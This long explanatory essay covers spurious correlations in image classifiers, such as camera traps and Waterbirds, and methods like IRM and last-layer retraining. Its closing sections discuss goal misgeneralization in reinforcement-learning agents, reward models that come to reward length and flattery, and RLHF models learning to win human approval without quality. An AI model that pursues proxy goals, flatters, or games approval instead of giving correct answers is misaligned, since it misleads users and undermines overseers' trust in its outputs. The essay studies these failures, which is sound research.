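The second classifier depends on the background equally in every row. But it would rank first in a test at a camera where the link is half as strong, and a researcher might conclude that ignoring the background is a mistake. In this example, relying on the background does harm only if the link falls below about 41% of its strength in training.

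Plotting many classifiers' accuracy in a new environment against their accuracy in familiar ones can also show whether a test meets Salaudeen and colleagues' criterion. The points often lie close to a rising line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) named this pattern, and iWildCam is among the collections it studied. Some researchers took the pattern to mean that spurious correlations rarely do harm in practice. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test that can properly expose reliance on such correlations should not produce a strong rising line, because the classifiers that gain the most from the background in familiar places lose the most in the new one.

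*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* checked the leading collections and found that most still show the rising line, so it regards most of them as unsuitable for judging methods like IRM. It lists the few suitable ones and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations. For camera traps, this might be a fire that clears the undergrowth at some sites while the same animals keep passing. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen says that his field tends to assume standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy, but that some critical uses need more protection from spurious correlations.

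The rising line is a less certain sign for any single collection, because classifiers also differ in how well they recognise animals. In the example above, a more accurate animal feature would raise accuracy in all four rows, including the one where the background's link is reversed. Classifiers that differed mainly in this way would produce a rising line even on a test where relying on the background lowers accuracy.

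Averages can also hide the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang, Beery and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that searches a test set for groups of pictures on which the usual pattern breaks down. The method found groups, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which classifiers with higher accuracy in familiar environments had lower accuracy. Some groups like this will always exist, because one can collect the pictures that the better classifiers got wrong. But chance is a less convincing explanation when the groups are so large and the pictures in each group share recognisable content.

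On this view, the Cloudera test camera looks like a more suitable test than it did at first. Between epochs 40 and 120, ordinary training reached 91% accuracy at the training cameras while its accuracy at the test camera fell, the opposite of a rising line. But the 91% is for images that the classifier had trained on, so this could be memorisation. The reversal of the species mix could also lower accuracy at the test camera, even if the scenery had no effect. A suitable test would have to change the link between scenery and species while keeping the species equally common at every camera.

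A better test would still leave the problem of choosing a model. If high accuracy in familiar environments no longer goes with high accuracy in new ones, it can't be used to pick the right model. DomainBed's version of the coloured digits includes an environment where the colours are reversed. IRM's average accuracy there was 70.2%, against 58.5% for ordinary training, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used test images to choose the settings. When they used images from the training environments instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. IRM could find a better classifier, but they couldn't identify it using the training data.

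More varied training environments seem to ease this difficulty. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports an experiment that added a fourth environment to the coloured digits. When the added environment kept the usual link between colour and label, accuracy in the environment with the reversed link stayed far below accuracy in the others. Most of that gap disappeared when the link was also reversed in the added environment.

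## Whether ordinary training already learns the animal

A classifier that fails to recognise a cow on a beach may never have learned what cows look like, or it may compute good cow features but still misclassify the image because its last layer gives too much weight to grass.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) trains the whole network, on the assumption that the representation needs fixing. If ordinary training already produces the animal features, only the last layer's weights need to change, which is a much smaller task. The frozen network in the Cloudera test would then look more like a sensible design than a handicap.

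### Why a network uses grass when the cow is enough

In most of the earlier examples, using the background helped the network predict the label because the animal feature was sometimes wrong. But networks also rely on the grass in clear photographs, where the cow alone is enough to determine the label. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) looked for the reason in tasks they made as easy as possible. The animal features always determine the label and have the same distribution in every environment, and the background takes only two values.

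Suppose an animal feature is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and a background feature is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. In 90% of the training pictures, the animal stands on its usual background. The classifier multiplies the animal feature by a weight a and the background feature by a weight b, adds the results, and labels the picture "cow" if the total is positive. The *max-margin classifier* has the smallest weights, measured by a² + b², that give every cow in the training set a score of at least 1 and every camel a score of at most −1. Here those weights are a = 1 and b = 0, so the background has no effect on the label. The correlation alone therefore can't explain why real classifiers use the background.

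Nagarajan and colleagues found two explanations. They call the first *geometric skew*. In real image collections, fitting more pictures takes larger weights, probably because a larger collection contains harder pictures. Most pictures show the usual background, so most of the hard ones do too. Suppose that some cows on grass and camels on sand are indistinct, with an animal feature of only ±0.5, while the few animals on the wrong background are all clear. A classifier that uses only the animal needs a = 2, so a² + b² is 4. With a = 1.33 and b = 0.33, every picture scores at least 1, and a² + b² is 1.89. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background to help classify the indistinct animals. For an even less distinct cow on sand, with an animal feature of 0.2, the score is 0.27 − 0.33 = −0.06, and the classifier answers "camel".

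They prove lower and upper limits on b in tasks of this kind. Let r be the size of the weights needed to fit only the pictures with the wrong background, divided by the size needed to fit all the pictures, using the animal alone in both cases. b lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the example r is 0.5, so b can take any value up to 1. As pictures with the wrong background become rarer, r falls towards 0 and the lower limit rises towards 1.

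*Statistical skew* comes from training in small steps, and it occurs even when every animal is clear. Both weights start at zero, so at first every picture has the same influence. If the animal weight, a, rises by 1 unit, for example, the background weight, b, rises by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps favour the animal, but they are tiny because the classifier is already mostly right. With a loss that shrinks exponentially as the score improves, b levels off at about 1.1 while a keeps growing, ever more slowly. As a result, b is a fifth of a after about 400 units of training time, but a tenth only after about 100,000, where one unit is the time a would need to grow from 0 to 1 at its initial speed. A stronger correlation makes the delay longer.

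To isolate statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a misleading feature that agreed with the label and one with a feature that disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates are no harder to fit than the originals, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the lopsided set relied more on the misleading feature. This happened with handwritten digits and with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to which the researchers added a coloured line. Camera traps naturally produce similar duplication, since a burst contains near-copies of the same deer beside the same tree.

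Both worked cases start with a linear classifier whose features are already given, so they assume that the animal feature is available and that the error comes from the weights. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network learns good animal features while it relies on the background.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, ran that experiment on Waterbirds, a collection of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background. The rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. The main score is *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations.

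Two networks had learned to recognise birds but still misclassified many of them because of the background. The first, an ordinary network, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, almost as high as the 94.7% of a network trained on evenly mixed backgrounds. The second, which had never seen a bird on the wrong background, scored 38.4% on the full pictures and 94% on the grey ones.

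A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds could not have learned to associate waterbirds with water, but it scored only 75.2% on the full pictures. Unfamiliar scenery alone can evidently lower accuracy, so a low worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that a network learned the misleading correlation.

The researchers' remedy, *deep feature reweighting*, goes as follows:

1. Train a network on all the training images in the ordinary way.
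2. Throw away its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a smaller set of images, held back from training, with equal numbers of each combination, so that the background no longer predicts the label.
4. Compute the frozen network's features for these images and train a new last layer on them, with a penalty that encourages it to drop features it doesn't need.

They repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Besides Waterbirds, they tested the method on CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in CelebA is to identify blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. In MultiNLI, words like "never" often appear with one of the labels, and in CivilComments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women often appear with the label "toxic". The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Group DRO needs to know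 the combination for every training example, while retraining needs it only for the held-out ones.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| CivilComments | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

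Retraining one layer does about as well as training the whole network with group DRO. It lowers average accuracy somewhat, as one would expect, because the background was a useful clue in the common pictures.

The network must have learned the features it needed to recognize birds before it was retrained on the small balanced set. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on that set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer.

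### Where the bird features came from

The network had trained on ImageNet before Waterbirds, so the features could have come from ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by leaving out one stage of training or the other. In every case below, they retrained the last layer on balanced data and reported worst-group accuracy.

| What the frozen features trained on | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
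| ImageNet, then the collection itself | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The collection only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, the network learned most of its bird features from ImageNet. Ordinary training on the misleading images added about four points, but produced poor features on its own. CelebA is better evidence that training on misleading data can teach the right features, but its misleading feature is a person's gender, not the background.

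Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found an even clearer case. A large network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet reached 94.0% on Waterbirds without training its features on any Waterbirds images, and 94.3% with that training. The bigger ImageNet includes many of the birds as classes. The researchers warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

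They also asked whether special training methods produce better features than ordinary training does. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ordinary training and 90.6% for group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of each model on balanced data, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%, so group DRO's advantage had been in its last layer. Across six image and text datasets, no special method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining.

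This result is the best evidence for the view that ordinary training learns a good enough representation. But the special methods in the comparison all give some groups or classes more weight. IRM wasn't among them, so the result is evidence against IRM only by analogy.

Researchers can also read a feature out of a network that never learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues made double images with a 0 or a 1 in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half, and the bottom picture set the label. They trained a network on the top digits alone, then retrained its last layer to identify the bottom pictures. The network reached 92.5% at telling 7s from 9s, 92.1% at telling coats from dresses and 61.4% at telling cars from trucks. For simple pictures, then, features learned for another purpose account for nearly all of the accuracy, and a high score after retraining is weak evidence of what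 the network learned.

That comparison helps show when ordinary training fails to learn the true feature. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the network's features were no better than these borrowed ones for telling coats from dresses or cars from trucks. When it matched in 99% of images, retraining recovered nearly the best possible accuracy in all three tasks. One exception in a hundred was enough for the network to learn what a truck looks like, even though it still relied mostly on the digit. The earlier example of the fallen tree, with ten raccoons for every 990 deer, has the same share of exceptions, but a raccoon in the undergrowth is much harder to recognize, and ten raccoons aren't many to learn from.

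### Finding pictures that break the correlation

The retraining step requires "a small dataset unaffected by spurious features" (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023). Such a dataset is easy to assemble for Waterbirds, whose creators pasted the birds onto backgrounds and recorded each pairing. For camera traps, it would require photos of deer without the fallen tree and raccoons with it, and similar photos for every other landmark.

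iWildCam's training cameras and classes make 44,226 combinations, and most of them have no pictures at all, because each camera has photographed only a few of the classes. Someone could balance a broader variable instead, such as day and night, but only after guessing that it was the problem.

A new camera is harder still. Kirichenko and colleagues contrast their method with a paper written independently at about the same time by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, the critics of IRM from the earlier section. That paper also finds that ordinary training learns good features for new environments, and that a last layer retrained on labelled images from the new environment does well. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski call this retraining "cheating", because the goal is to manage without such images. A biologist can legitimately label a few hundred pictures from her new camera, but she is then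 no longer relying on what was stable at the old cameras.

To do without balanced data, Kirichenko and colleagues suggest looking for the features that predict the label robustly across all the training data. This applies the invariance idea to the last layer alone. The problem would then be linear, so the earlier theorems about linear models would roughly apply, including the requirement for more environments than background features. Even with good features in the network, the method would still need cameras that differ in the right way.

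A recent method tries to find the neglected pictures without knowing what they have in common. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, start from an ordinary network and some held-out labelled images:

1. Give each image a weight that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls.
2. Find the few directions in the network's features along which the heavily weighted images vary most.
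3. Learn a correction to the network's scores that can use only those directions.

Without information about which groups mattered, this method gave the best worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets, which include Waterbirds and CelebA but no camera traps. On the other two, it was within a point of the best. The method learns from the network's mistakes on held-out images, so it needs some images where relying on the background leads to errors. If the fallen tree also perfectly predicts the label in the held-out images, the network makes no mistakes there for the method to correct.

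The same researchers give a reason to be careful with methods that protect only the groups somebody thought of. They prove that there is always some group whose omission means that either ordinary training was already optimal for the remaining groups, or some classifier that is optimal for those groups does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would.

### Features that are present but tangled

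A network could also hold animal features in a form that the last layer can't use. Suppose one of its features is a number that rises when the image contains either a cow or grass. Lowering the last layer's weight on that number reduces the influence of both. If the cow and the grass affect separate numbers, the weight on the grass number can be lowered without changing the weight on the cow number.

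Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, call the separated kind of representation *factorized*, meaning that changing the object moves the representation within one set of directions and changing the background moves it within another set at right angles to the first. To test whether networks with factorized representations cope better, they pasted objects onto coloured backgrounds or photographs of scenes. Each object appeared on its usual background in 70% of the images in one training environment and in 90% or 100% in the other.

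Each network was tested in two ways. In the first test, clear objects appear on the wrong backgrounds, so the network should ignore the background. In the second, the objects are blurred, fogged or otherwise degraded but always appear on their usual backgrounds, so the network should use the background. Across 170 networks for each image collection, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.94 for coloured backgrounds and −0.88 for scenes. IRM and four other methods meant to find causal features improved the first score and significantly lowered the second.

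This supports the earlier case for using the habitat to identify a blurred leopard, although the second test overstates how useful the background is, because the background is never misleading there. A classifier used at real cameras would have to handle both kinds of picture, in unknown proportions.

The networks that did best on both tests tended to have more factorized representations, with a heavy weight on the object and a small one on the background. To check that these properties caused the better scores, Ying and colleagues directly changed how separate the object and background features were and how much each counted. The results confirmed that both properties affect performance. Only the backgrounds differed between the right and wrong pairings, so the study isolates their effect, but it used artificial pictures and small networks.

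Ordinary training on Waterbirds seems to produce networks that represent the bird and the background fairly separately. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a full picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This would help explain why retraining only the last layer works so well on Waterbirds.

Last-layer retraining may work less well elsewhere. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) train the whole representation to ignore the background. They use an image generator to paint new surroundings around each object, train the network to give all versions of the same object similar features, and finish with group DRO. Their worst-group accuracies are below, alongside those they list for last-layer retraining.

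| Collection | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Whole representation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 92.3% | 92.5% |
| NICO++ | 74.9% | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| MetaShift | 61.3% | 72.8% | 81.7% |

Shaping the whole representation produced no meaningful gain on two of the three collections. On MetaShift it gained nine points, so the features from ordinary training were apparently not good enough there. Some of that gain may come from more varied pictures, because two other methods that create new training images reached about 78%. Yadav and colleagues also used group labels during training, which last-layer retraining does not. Their method needs information about which part of the picture is the object, whereas IRM was supposed to identify this by comparing environments.

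### What large pretrained networks bring to a new camera

If most of the bird features on Waterbirds came from ImageNet, most of the animal features on wildlife photographs might too. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the images used to pretrain networks before fine-tuning them on iWildCam. They measured *effective robustness*, which is how much better a network does on unseen cameras than expected from its score on familiar ones.

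The number of pretraining images mattered most. Networks pretrained on 5,000 images were about as robust as those with no pretraining, but with 25,000 they were clearly more robust, even though iWildCam itself supplied about 129,000 training images. For a fixed total, it made no difference whether the images came from many classes or few.

The subject of the pretraining pictures hardly affected robustness. Networks pretrained on 600 classes of inanimate objects were as robust as those pretrained on 400 classes of animals, with about 600,000 images in each case, though the animal pictures gave slightly higher scores overall. Stray animals in the object pictures are unlikely to explain this, since only 1.1% of 20,000 ImageNet pictures checked contained both an animal and an object. The robustness to new cameras can't have come from knowledge of particular animals. It may have come from a general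 ability to pick out shapes under different conditions, which would make a raccoon easier to learn from few pictures.

This doesn't show that pretraining reduced reliance on the background. The unseen cameras also differ in lighting, angle and species, and pretraining could have helped with any of these.

A test on everyday photographs does isolate the effect of the background. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and gave it a new last layer for nine broad classes, trained on 45,000 ordinary pictures. The network correctly classified 92% of objects shown against black but only 86% of objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Training on more than a million images had not stopped backgrounds from misleading it. Retraining the last layer on pictures with shuffled backgrounds improved the result but slightly lowered accuracy on normal photographs.

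By 2026, biologists could use much larger networks trained on images of living things. One of them, BioCLIP 2, can distinguish more than 800,000 species. It works *zero-shot*, by comparing a photograph with the written names of the candidate species, so it needs no labelled pictures from the camera being tested. In the study by Jeon and colleagues, it scored above 90% at some of the 546 cameras and below 80% at others. It learned nothing from those cameras during the test, so it could not have learned to use their particular fallen trees as cues. Where it does well, it must already have features that identify the local animals.

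The reason for the model's poor results at other cameras is less clear. Jeon and colleagues gave it crops around each animal, but enlarged the boxes by 50% to keep some of the surroundings, so the background could still have caused errors. They also gave it a list of the species to expect at each camera, and some lists make the task harder than others. Telling deer from raccoons, for example, is easier than distinguishing several kinds of antelope. The score counts every species equally, so a simple difference in how common each animal is can't explain the results. Lighting, distance and poor views are also possible causes, and nobody varied the background separately.

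BioCLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy averaged 75.8% at 20 of the cameras. Further training in the ordinary way, on all the labelled pictures each camera had collected so far, lowered its accuracy on that camera's next batch to 53.2%. A procedure that changed only a small number of the network's parameters and compensated for the shortage of rare species raised it to 82.2%.

A network that could already recognise many of these animals got much worse after ordinary training at the site where it would be used. Jeon and colleagues attribute the drop to small, unbalanced sets of labelled pictures and to changes over time in the scenery and the species, but they don't say how much each contributed. The drop also doesn't show whether ordinary training damaged the animal features or only changed how the network weighed them. Someone could check this by freezing the network after that training and fitting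 a new last layer on balanced pictures.

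## Whether the argument carries over to learned goals and rewards

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, face the same problem in systems that act or judge. In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they go well. If something other than the intended goal was always present when the agent earned its reward, the agent may have learned to pursue that instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They think this might be more dangerous than incompetence, which can only cause accidents.

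The parts of the argument correspond as follows.

| | Camera traps | A video game | Judging a chatbot's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system should track | The animal | The coin | The quality of the answer |
| The correlate | A fallen tree, darkness | The end of the level | Length, flattery |
| An environment | One camera | One set of levels | One group of labellers |
| What training uses | The annotation | The game's reward | People's preferences |

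### The coin at the end of the level

The video game, CoinRun, has computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still crossed the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

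Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

"The end of the level" could mean either moving right or reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues separated the two by making the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was in view made no discernible difference to those estimates. The part that chose the agent's movements and the part that estimated reward had learned different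 correlates of the coin instead of the coin itself.

When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level during training was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Other games need more variety. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around that corner during training.

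Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors might help, but they didn't test this. The method couldn't have helped with the original levels, where the coin and the end always coincide, just as raccoons and darkness did at Cloudera's cameras. Once 2% of the levels separated the coin from the end, ordinary training produced most of the improvement.

Retraining only the last layer, which worked so well on Waterbirds, might not rescue a CoinRun agent. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, there is no coin feature for a new last layer to use. (Langosco and colleagues' agents did miss the coin slightly less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so theirs may have responded to it a little.)

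### Searching for the levels that separate two goals

Exceptions can also be too rare to affect what the agent learns. Suppose the highest possible score on any level is 1, and the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the end loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average score could produce this agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this and proposes training against an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is largest. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary will keep choosing levels where the coin is away from the end.

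They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within some small amount of the lowest achievable, its score is within that same amount of the best possible on any mix of the levels available to the adversary. In their experiments on simple grid worlds, training methods based on this idea were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, though they sometimes failed too. The proof assumes that someone can build levels that separate the two goals and that the reward is correct in those levels, which are both easy to arrange when the intended goal is a coin.

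Armstrong and colleagues didn't use rewards in the new levels. Their method, a proprietary one from Aligned AI, compared unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins against the training images. It produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. The intended goal couldn't be identified from the training levels, so a person had to choose, and could do so by looking at one picture for each goal. An agent given the chosen goal collected the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals.

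### Huskies on snow

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, gives human judgement a much larger role. In her example, every husky in a labelled collection of dog photographs is on snow, while some in a new, unlabelled collection are on grass. "White pixels at the bottom mean husky" fits the labels as well as a description of the dog does, and there is no second environment in which the snow is missing. But people find the description of the dog far more plausible. The proposal uses that preference as follows:

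1. Search for written instructions, z, on how to label the photographs, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. Score each candidate by log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z). The first term is how plausible people find the instructions in themselves. The second is how probable people who accept the instructions would consider each known label yᵢ, given its photograph xᵢ.
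3. Give the best instructions to people, and have them label photographs from the new collection.
4. Train a network on those labels.

People would take far too long to rate every candidate, so networks learn to imitate their ratings. Each network handles only the kind of case it was trained on, and people do the generalizing from snow to grass.

The plausibility people assign to a rule easily breaks a tie, but it may not outweigh the evidence for a correlate that predicts better. In the earlier example of two cameras, the tree rule was right on 99% of 2,000 images and the animal rule on 95%. If the instructions include those reliabilities, the second term favours the tree rule by a factor of about 10¹²⁴, so the animal rule wins only if people find it more plausible than the tree rule by a larger factor. The formula exaggerates the evidence by treating images from one camera as independent.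 Instructions that mention both clues might still work, because people know that one particular tree won't help classify images from other cameras.

The proposal assumes that people's sense of what is plausible is correct, that they can understand and apply the instructions, and that networks can imitate them reliably. Barnes doubts that text can efficiently convey everything a vision network has learned. One alternative is to give people a network with notes on what its parts detect. But a snow detector mislabelled "husky detector" would fit the training data just as well, so people would have to notice that it doesn't use ears or fur. Barnes is less sure how the scheme would work for subjects such as protein folding, where human intuition is weak, and she describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

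### Reward models that ignore length and flattery

Nobody can write a formula that measures how good an answer is for every question, so chatbot developers often train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers. The model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a large positive difference into nearly 100%. The developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). If people usually chose the longer answer, the reward model may reward length itself, and the chatbot will then learn to pad its answers.

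Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into bins by length, or by some other feature that shouldn't matter, and penalise the reward model when the distribution of its scores differs between bins. One version of the penalty compares all the answers together. The other compares preferred and rejected answers separately, which is a form of class-conditional invariance.

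To test this on flattery, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of the preferred answer 80% of the time and in front of the rejected one 20% of the time. For 92.67% of the test questions, the chatbot trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 of its sampled answers. The first version of the penalty lowered that share to 62.64%, and the second lowered it to 19.78%.

The earlier objection to matching features across environments may explain the difference. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% were preferred, compared with 20% of those without it. Even a perfect reward model that ignored the phrase would therefore score the two groups differently, and only the first version penalises that difference. But the order was reversed when the task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. On reviews that didn't mention the misleading topic, accuracy averaged about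 61% with the second version, 74% with an ordinary reward model and 88% with the first version.

The flattery test is also limited because the user in each question had suggested the correct answer, so "you are right" was true. The test shows that a penalty can suppress a known phrase, but not that it stops a chatbot from agreeing with mistakes. Someone also has to name the irrelevant feature beforehand. Wang, Zhao and colleagues say they want the reward model to learn true causal relationships, and explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true.

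*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method designed to avoid listing the irrelevant features. A large language model lists the qualities that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance, then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also pair two answers with an unrelated question, which makes both answers useless, and train the reward model to score them equally.

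On RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs, one reward model trained with Crome picked the better answer 87.8% of the time. A rival method scored 82.5% and ordinary training scored 81.2%. Much of the gain was on safety questions, and Crome did worse than the rival on difficult chat questions in three of six set-ups. When the researchers changed the wording but not the meaning, Crome's accuracy still fell by 19.8%, compared with 21.5% for the rival.

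Even with the unrelated questions, a reward model could learn to treat all off-topic answers alike and still prefer longer answers when they are on topic. Crome also depends on the language model's list. If that list includes thoroughness as a mark of quality, the reward model may still favor longer answers.

Srivastava and colleagues explicitly assume invariance: if other people repeated the labelling, the relationship between the causal qualities and the reward would stay the same, while correlations with length or style might change. But Crome never compares groups of labellers. It relies on the language model's list instead, much as Barnes relies on what humans find plausible.

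In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare environments that are different wordings of the same request. They first tried penalising differences in average reward between wordings. A model can shrink the difference by improving on the hard wordings or by getting worse on the easy ones. With one training algorithm, the share of new safety requests that the model handled correctly in every wording fell from 13.7% to 8.8%.

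They then chose wordings whose answers a computer can check, such as multiple-choice questions, and used the penalty only to pull the other wordings towards these. The share rose to 60.8%. The improvement depended on each request having at least one environment with a trustworthy training signal.

### Whether the goal is the same in every environment

Game designers can create new environments more easily than biologists can, because moving a coin takes almost no work and the game's code ensures that the coin causes the reward wherever it is. For a reward model, the environments could be groups of labellers. The argument would then assume that every group values the same things in an answer, just as it assumes that animals look much the same at every camera.

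That premise is doubtful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the usual preference model assumes all labellers judge in the same way, though real labellers differ in expertise, attention and values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. In such cases the intended goal varies, and a reward model that kept only what every group agreed on would lose part of that goal.

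A correlate can be more stable than the goal. Suppose specialists prefer the more accurate of two answers 90% of the time, while other labellers, who miss many errors, do so 60% of the time. Both groups prefer the more confident answer 70% of the time. Confidence is then predictively invariant and accuracy isn't. A method that selects for invariance would therefore keep confidence and discard accuracy, much as IRMv1 came to rely on colour when shape became the less stable clue.

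Training may also leave the goal undefined. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether they meant "line" or "yellow", and no number of levels with yellow lines could settle which they meant.

### When approval is present every time

Human approval is a harder case than darkness or the end of a level, because it is a cause of the reward. In RLHF, the quality of an answer affects whether people approve of it, and their approval determines the reward. Quality changes the reward only through approval, so a worse answer gets a higher reward if it impresses the labellers more. Approval therefore predicts the reward in every environment where labellers supply the reward, and a method that correctly found the direct, invariant cause of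 the reward would find approval rather than quality.

Camera-trap labels can also differ from the true species, but annotators seldom mislabel a clearly visible raccoon. People are much less reliable when they judge answers they can't check. Barnes's proposal is meant for this situation. For the most part, developers can train a model only on questions that people can answer. On those questions, "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would give" lead to the same reply. A model that had learned the second rule would keep giving the answers a person would give to harder questions, even if it had learned enough to answer them correctly.

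To tell the two rules apart, trainers need questions that people would get wrong but whose correct answers the trainers know. These questions would separate approval from correctness, just as pictures of raccoons in daylight would separate darkness from raccoons. Barnes notes that experiments can supply some of them, but expects they wouldn't cover everything a model might have learned. A better causal model wouldn't remove the need for such questions, because an agent that understood exactly how quality leads to approval could also work out how to win approval without quality.
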